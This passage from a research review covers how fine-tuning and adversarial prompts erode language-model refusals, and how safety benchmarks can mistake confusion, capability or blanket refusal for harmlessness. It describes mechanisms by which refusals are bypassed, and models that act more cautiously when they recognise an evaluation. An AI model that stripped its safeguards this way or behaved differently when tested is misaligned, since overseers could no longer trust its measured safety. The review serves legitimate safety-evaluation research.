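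To check that these patterns affected behaviour, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, expecting the answer no. When they shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern for harmful requests, the models tended to answer yes, but the answer was still no when the shift was towards the pattern for refusing. This difference is strong evidence that the two patterns are separate.

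Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar result for three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After the models were trained on 300 harmful examples, simple classifiers that read their late layers could still rank a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time.

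A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, and it may partly be detecting alarming vocabulary. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested what Olmo 3 7B used by swapping internal activity between the two requests in each of 42 pairs. The model's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, while its answers to questions about right and wrong drew on much more. A less direct comparison with three other models gave similar results, except that Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content.

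The harm signal can also persist while the model is answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, at least when researchers insert a formatting marker and read the model's internal activity at that point. So in principle, a developer could use the signal to stop a reply that has already started.

### A hundred harmless examples

If fine-tuning damages a model's refusals but not its ability to recognize harmful requests, the model should both lose and regain its safety quickly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Before further fine-tuning, none of the resulting models complied with any of 330 harmful requests.

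The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 100 randomly chosen examples from Alpaca. The table shows the results and the scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model and extra safety training | Harmful compliance, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 6.2% and 75.4% | 68.6 and 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 256 examples | 0% and 85.7% | 66.5 and 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 examples | 0% and 59.6% | 63.1 and 47.2 |
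| Qwen2.5, 256 examples | 0% and 72.4% | 74.0 and 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 examples | 0% and 67.5% | 73.7 and 68.7 |

Even with about 40 times as much extra safety training, the Llama model ended up complying with most harmful requests. A version trained with DPO did no better, as its compliance rate rose from 0% to 67%.

Other learned abilities declined much less. The researchers trained separate models to answer science questions, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 examples. Accuracy dropped from 91% to 77% for Llama and from 96% to 91% for Qwen. Scores on a test of recalling news articles fell by 6.4 points for Llama and 1.5 points for Qwen.

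The MMLU results show that the Llama models also lost some general ability, though. Guessing on this four-option test gives about 25%, so a fall from 66.5 to 52.5 removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Qwen is a clearer case of damage mainly to refusals, because the version with 256 safety examples lost only three points on MMLU while its harmful compliance rose to 72%.

Guo and colleagues also trained the models fairly intensively, updating all the parameters and going through the 100 examples five times. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, compliance in the two extra-trained Llama models rose to just 24.5% and 11.0%. With 5,000 examples, it reached 58.8% and 31.2%. Differences like these may explain why *Safety Offset Learning* found almost no loss of safety after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

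Differences in training may also explain why studies disagree about which data are safe. The Shenyang researchers kept harmful compliance at 5% or lower by choosing the examples with the lowest predicted risk. Guo and colleagues selected examples in a similar way, but the Llama models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Choosing the data carefully may not be enough if the training is too aggressive.

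### The route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues think a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training connects this representation to a refusal near the end of the network. They call the connection "output-side routing". In their view, benign fine-tuning disrupts the connection without erasing the representation.

To look for this, the researchers calculated which first word the model would favour if each layer were the last. In the safety-trained Llama model, scores for refusal words overtook those for compliance words in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher. This pattern closely resembles the two-reply calculation above and is the most direct evidence from inside the model that compliance can win without the refusal signal disappearing.

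They then copied activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. A large effect is expected here whatever caused the damage, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. Copying earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers were overriding the refusal.

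The researchers' explanation for the fragility relies on "sharpness", which measures how much a behaviour changes when the parameters change slightly. For a small change of size α in one direction, the effect on behaviour is roughly

½ · λ · α²

where λ is the sharpness in that direction. After benign fine-tuning, λ for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. The same small change would then disturb refusals far more than before.

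But the increase in sharpness may be a result of the model losing its refusals, so it doesn't establish why the model lost them so easily. The researchers measured sharpness using example refusals, and a model that no longer tends to give those refusals would need larger adjustments to produce them, which alone can raise the measured sharpness.

Safety could be restored with little training, as the routing theory predicts. After training on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and after training on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the response with an apology such as "I'm sorry" also reduced compliance without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other.

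The effect of the opening is weak evidence that the earlier safety training survived, because pretrained models with no safety training responded the same way in the 2024 experiments. The quick retraining is better evidence, but the researchers tested the repaired models mainly on knowledge and reasoning, so some of the recovery could have come from the models refusing too much.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to a reply

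Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, developed a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single reply. It requires both the pretrained model and its fine-tuned version:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt.
2. At each layer, give the same input to the matching layer of the pretrained model. Its output is the pretraining part.
3. Subtract this from the fine-tuned layer's output to get the fine-tuning part.
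4. Add up each part across all the layers, at the last token of the prompt.

If P and F are the sizes of the two totals, the tuning contribution is

TuCo = F / (P + F)

For example, if P is 80 and F is 20, TuCo is 0.2.

The researchers weakened or strengthened the fine-tuning part by up to 25% to check that it affects behaviour. This changed the opinions models expressed about politics and religion, and slightly changed their MMLU scores.

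Adversarial prompts generally lowered TuCo, and those that got past the model's refusals tended to have the lowest values. In four of six models, a successful prompt had a lower TuCo than an unsuccessful one in more than 80% of comparisons. The figure was 66% for Vicuna 13B and 51% for Llama 3 8B, where almost no prompts succeeded.

Nuti and colleagues see this as support for competing objectives, with pretraining in conflict with fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning component they measure includes both instruction tuning and safety training, so a low TuCo can't show that instruction-following outweighed refusal. It fits better with the idea that the influence of safety training had weakened and the model was relying more on what it learned in pretraining.

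### Pretrained and instruction-tuned pairs

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause harmful output. They used six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their prompts came in pairs that differed by only a few words, such as requests for tutorials on making a bomb and making a book.

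Researchers ran a model on a harmful prompt but replaced the activity in one part of it with that part's activity on a harmless prompt. They then measured how much closer the model's next-word predictions came to its predictions for the harmless prompt. If the distance between the two sets of predictions fell from 1.0 to 0.8, for example, that part of the model had an effect of 0.2.

The largest effects came from late layers, mainly from their MLP blocks, which transform information at each word, rather than their attention blocks, which bring in information from other words. Replacing the final layer's activity made the predictions less similar. Ganguli and Moraffah suggest that the late layers produce a signal of harm and that the final layer acts as a gate that lets the model comply or refuse.

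Instruction tuning did not consistently change the effect of the late MLP blocks. Their largest effect was about 0.01 in the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and 0.05 in the instruction-tuned version, but about 0.15 in both versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

The study's results agree with Guo and colleagues' conclusion that late processing matters, but the researchers measured only the next word, and a change in that word could reflect just a change of topic. In the bomb and book example, one replacement changed the most likely next word from "calor" to "shelter". Neither word clearly begins a refusal or a harmful answer, although the researchers describe the change as bypassing the model's safeguards.

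### Why size could work in both directions

A larger model may be better both at recognising harm and at following instructions. Suppose a small model scores refusing at 2 and complying at 1, so under a softmax it complies 27% of the time. In a larger model, better instruction-following raises the compliance score to 2. If better recognition of harm raises the refusal score to 4, the larger model complies only 12% of the time. But if an adversarial prompt hides the harm and the refusal score rises only to 2.5, the larger model complies 38% of the time.

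Greater ability could therefore make a model both safer on plain requests and less safe on adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with some measures of ability in their survey of small models.

Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that larger models recognise harm better. Bai and colleagues' detector of harmful requests worked better on the largest model's activity than on the smallest's. But the classifiers in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* already scored above 0.97 on a model with 3 billion parameters, so larger models may be only slightly better at recognising obviously harmful requests.

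The evidence that better instruction-following makes larger models comply more with harmful requests is almost entirely behavioural. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests in one encoded form, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and usually failed to understand them. With role-play prompts, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied more often than GPT-4. The two models also differed in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

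Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't resolve competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. They also expect models to gain abilities that safety training won't cover unless developers extend it. The results with encoded requests support the second claim more directly than the first.

Other explanations of the size trend are more speculative. Gao and colleagues suggested that the largest Qwen3 model had become too inclined to help, and the rise in unsafe replies among the Gemma 3 models might have a similar explanation. Neither result came with measurements of the models' internal signals for recognising harm or complying.

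Ganguli and Moraffah found that the effects they measured spread over more layers in larger models. This could make harmful behaviour harder to correct in one place, but it doesn't show whether recognition or instruction-following had grown more. Calculating Guo and colleagues' layer-by-layer scores for refusal and compliance words for several sizes of one model family, all with the same safety training, could help answer that. Guo and colleagues studied only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much larger models lose their refusals in the same way.

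## Whether the tests measure harmlessness or something else

A model can score well on a harmlessness test by recognising harmful requests and declining them, but also by misunderstanding the requests or refusing nearly everything. Size and fine-tuning can change all three behaviours, so a trend in test scores isn't necessarily a trend in harmlessness.

### Replies that miss the point

Most tests count confused replies as safe. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, put such replies in a category of their own. Each reply gets one of four labels:

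- **Harmful compliance:** the model understood the request and gave usable help, with or without a warning.
- **Safe response:** the model understood the request and gave no usable help.
- **Comprehension failure:** the model misread the request or answered a different one.
- **Indeterminate:** the reply was empty or too garbled to label.

The comprehension failure rate (CFR) is C / N, where C is the number of comprehension failures and N is the number of replies.

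Maddula took 300 plain harmful requests and rewrote each in six ways that changed how the text was written but not what it asked for. Five small models answered all versions. The table compares the plain requests with the rewritten set that was hardest for the models to read.

| Model | Harmful compliance, plain | Harmful compliance, hardest set | CFR, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
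| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |

Going by harmful compliance alone, Gemma 3 4B did perfectly on the hardest set and Gemma 2 9B did slightly worse. But Gemma 3 understood almost none of the requests. When asked about manufacturing a chemical, it gave plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Gemma 2 understood most of the requests and gave safe responses to 83%.

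On another of the altered sets, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 91% to 8%, but it misunderstood 84% of the requests. It complied with more than half of those it understood.

The failure rates are probably somewhat too high. A human annotator checked 29 responses labelled as comprehension failures from the three hardest sets, agreed with 19 of the labels, and thought the model had understood and declined in six others. Even if a third of the labels were wrong, Gemma 3 would still have misunderstood most of the hardest set. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models, which may have made the altered text harder for them to read.

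Every model misunderstood fewer than 1% of the plain requests, so confusion can't explain why several surveys found that small models complied more often with plain requests. On adversarial prompts, though, confusion could hide a safety advantage of larger models or even make them look less safe than small ones.

### Planning ability and attention to danger

Larger models can also look safer just because they are better at the task. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning a robot's actions. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table completes the task but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The models had to notice the danger themselves. A program checked each plan against fixed rules, so the results didn't depend on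 a judge's opinion.

The researchers measured three things:

- **Feasibility (F):** the share of tasks for which the plan works.
- **Safety intention (SI):** the share for which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it works.
- **Safety (S):** the share for which the plan works and avoids danger.

Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised feasibility by 26.8 percentage points, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by 4.5. Safety therefore improved 0.45 times as fast as feasibility (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55), and safety intention improved 0.17 times as fast (0.05 to 0.34).

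Zhang and colleagues found that safety was close to the product of the other two measures:

S ≈ F × SI

Two Llama models show what this means for size.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Safety intention | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| Product of the two | 0.2% | 27.3% |

Most of the larger model's apparent safety gain came from making more plans that worked. If it had planned better but been no more attentive to danger, the product would still have risen to 21.7% (0.525 × 0.414). If it had been more attentive to danger but planned no better, the product would have stayed at about 0.3%.

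The formula fitted all 23 models in the study very closely (R² = 0.99). This is partly a result of the definition, since a plan counts as safe only if it works and avoids danger. But the product would be a poor estimate if the plans that worked were much more or less dangerous than the rest, so the close fit suggests that planning well and avoiding danger were nearly independent.

A failed plan doesn't count as safe here, so the weak models look less safe. Failure makes them look safer in Maddula's test, as it does in any test that counts every confused reply as safe. The same improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another.

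Three proprietary reasoning models did much better at avoiding danger. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached a safety intention of 81%, and two Gemini Pro models reached 72% and 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 50% and 55%, about the same as the open models. Open models that reasoned at length stayed below 57%. Training may explain the difference, but the companies don't publish the models' sizes or enough about their training to confirm this.

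These results concern whether a model notices danger in an innocent request. A model that overlooks the child near the knife might still reliably refuse to help someone plan an attack, so the 0.17 ratio can't be applied to refusals.

### A harmfulness judge and a refusal judge

Fine-tuning can also make a model look less safe on one score but not on another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections, using Llama Guard 3 to classify whether each reply was harmful and the SORRY-Bench judge to classify whether the model had complied.

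The two judges often gave conflicting results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. As it trained longer on Alpaca, its rate of harmful replies fell while its compliance rate generally rose. Longer training therefore seemed to make the model safer by the first measure and less safe by the second.

Both judges could be right, since a model can comply without producing much harm. The two judges' results agreed more closely for the larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models write less coherent replies, which are harder to judge. If so, the choice of judge matters most for the smallest models in a size comparison.

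Some fine-tuned models stopped giving proper replies. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27% to 49% for this model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but some of that increase probably comes from Llama Guard misclassifying meaningless replies.

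The choice of questions could also reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies much less often than its parent on SORRY-Bench, but more often on another of the four collections.

### Comparing versions that learned the task equally well

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a fine-tuned model's performance on its new task as well as its safety. Their results with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the fine-tuned weights to preserve refusals, show why. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics.

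| Version | Correct mathematics answers | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA version had learned hardly any mathematics, so its low rate of harmful replies is weak evidence for the method. The most accurate SafeLoRA version is better evidence, because it had learned nearly as much as the ordinarily fine-tuned model and gave less than half as many harmful replies. With a science dataset, however, SafeLoRA made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both less accurate and less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did.

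### How much results change between runs

The same research group, at the National Research Council Canada, had earlier checked how much small changes in an experiment affect the result (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine details such as the order of the examples. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests.

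In every case, fine-tuning raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme example, the same Llama model trained on the same data fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. A team that trained one copy of each model could easily mistake such a gap for the effect of a different dataset or a new defence.

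Results also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly with some randomness in its replies. Fine-tuned models generally varied more than their parent models. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic insults on another.

The judge sometimes labeled a reply as fulfilling the request even when the reply was harmless. When someone asked for insults to use on a relative, a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague sentence about the economy, and the Mistral model supplied a list of crude insults. The judge labeled both as fulfilling the request. A separate toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for the Llama reply and 0.90 for the Mistral reply.

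To find out what caused the increase, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. The resulting model was much less harmful than the versions trained on the original answers. The questions and the training method were the same, so the content or style of the original answers probably caused most of the increase.

The study is less clear about how the parent models had been trained. It describes both as instruction-tuned, but gives the names and links of the pretrained versions. If the researchers used the pretrained versions, some of the increase would come from models learning to answer requests rather than from losing safety training.

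### Refusing more of everything

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). They concluded that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how vulnerable it is.

That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation depends heavily on one model. Airavata refused more than three times as many harmless requests as any other model. Recalculating from the published results without Airavata gives a correlation of about −0.38. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.31 with Airavata included. Neither figure is statistically significant, but both are negative, so stricter models may produce somewhat less harmful content. (The published table has 22 models, one more than the paper counts.)

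Size didn't consistently affect the two kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and producing harmful content. Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless requests than Llama 3.1 8B (0.3% compared with 3.7%) but produced harmful content more often (4.4% compared with 0.5%). Of the DeepSeek models distilled from R1, the 32B model did better on both than the 7B model, producing harmful content 15.7% of the time compared with 29.7%. A test of only refusals of harmless requests would have shown improvement with size in both families.

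The audit's two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). On one set of hateful prompts, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe content at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about indirect help and replies with disclaimers. Deniz and colleagues often saw the largest Gemma 3 model add a disclaimer before helping, so the choice of judge could also affect a measured trend with model size.

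### Eight tests and 192 models

A much larger study found a clearer trade-off. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety tests. Item response theory comes from human testing, where it separates how able a person is from how hard the questions were. For a safety test, the chance that a model passes a given item is

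P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on whatever the test measures, b is the item's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the item separates models. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If θ is 2 higher than b and a is 1, it is 88%.

The researchers estimated θ for each of 134 models on each test and compared the results. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which mainly reward refusing harmful requests, ranked the models very similarly (a correlation of 0.89). Both correlated strongly and negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests therefore usually refused more of the harmless ones too.

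This doesn't fully contradict Al Hasan and Biswas. Their audit measured how often models produced unsafe content, which a model can avoid without refusing. It also covered far fewer models and used raw rates, so Airavata had a lot of influence on the results. Together, the studies suggest that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, but that how often a model refuses is a poor guide to how much harmful content it produces.

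An average of several tests can reward indiscriminate refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A model that refuses 70% of the harmful requests in each of the first two tests and answers 60% of the harmless ones in the third also averages 67%, though it is far more useful.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Contextual harm comes mainly from AdvBench and a health test, the only two of the eight tests that detect refusals by matching set phrases. This factor may therefore partly reflect how the tests were scored, and the researchers warn against treating the three names as established properties.

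Models may also behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. The researchers imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then used two checks, one for unlikely patterns of passes and failures and one for changes from the model's earlier results. Together, the checks caught 94% to 97% of these runs. A model trained to hide the change might be harder to catch. If larger models recognise tests more often, they could look safer in a comparison than they are in use, but the study didn't examine that.

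### When one test combines different harms

A single test can combine several kinds of behaviour, and it can also be too easy to show much difference between model sizes. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four tests of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Models passed 92% to 94% of the items on three of them. Deniz and colleagues found a similar pattern on older tests, where the four Gemma 3 models scored almost the same.

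HarmBench was harder, with a pass rate of 67% across 81 models. But a model's results on one part of it were a poor guide to its results on the rest. The researchers hid some of the results and tried to predict them. Predictions based on one overall tendency to refuse had an error of 0.322 at best, compared with 0.258 for predictions that treated direct requests, requests with a longer context and copyright requests separately. (The error measure is log-loss, for which lower is better.)

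About a quarter of the HarmBench items are requests for copyrighted text. A model that always reproduces song lyrics and book passages but passes everything else would score about 75%, the same as a model that never reproduces them but fails a third of the requests about crime, weapons and other harms. If larger models have memorized more copyrighted text, their scores could be lower even if they are no more likely to help with crime.

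### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' safety scores. They also compared the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model.

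Scores on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with training computation. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, both correlations were about 0.62. For comparison, the study cites a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, reports that around half of the safety tests were highly correlated with capability.

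A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better "safety" score and advertise it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. But MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mainly measure how much people like the replies, so these two correlations are weak evidence about how models handle harmful requests. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

Despite a high correlation, a test may still measure something about harmlessness. Recognising a disguised threat takes some ability, and developers' budgets could affect both scores, as in the surveys. But the correlation does mean that a larger model's better score isn't enough evidence that its developer did anything specifically to make it safer.

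### What a sound comparison needs

In a comparison of sizes, researchers should keep the pretraining data and later training the same where they can, and otherwise stay within one family and generation. They should also run every model with the same compression, prompt format, reasoning setting and randomness, and leave out any external filters. For each size, they should report:

- the shares of refusals, safer help, confused replies and harmful answers, with answers that carry a warning listed separately
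- results for plain requests, adversarial prompts and harmless requests, without averaging them together
- scores on an ordinary ability test
- how often the judge agrees with people, since Pal found that agreement was worst for the smallest models

Researchers comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent should name the exact parent and state whether it had safety training. If the parent was only pretrained, they should also test the official assistant made from it. They should choose which version of the fine-tuned model to test as a user would, by how well it does its new task, and check that it still writes coherent replies. Training another copy of the parent on its own answers, as Fraser and colleagues did, helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. Results on harmless requests also matter, because safety training added to repair a model can make it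 refuse too much.

Studies also need enough requests to detect small differences between models. If one model complies with 5% of harmful requests and another with 8%, a study needs about 1,050 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many fine-tuning studies used 330 or 440. Sending the same requests to both models and comparing the replies in pairs can reduce the number needed. But adding requests doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed, so researchers also need to repeat the fine-tuning several times with different seeds and report the range of results.
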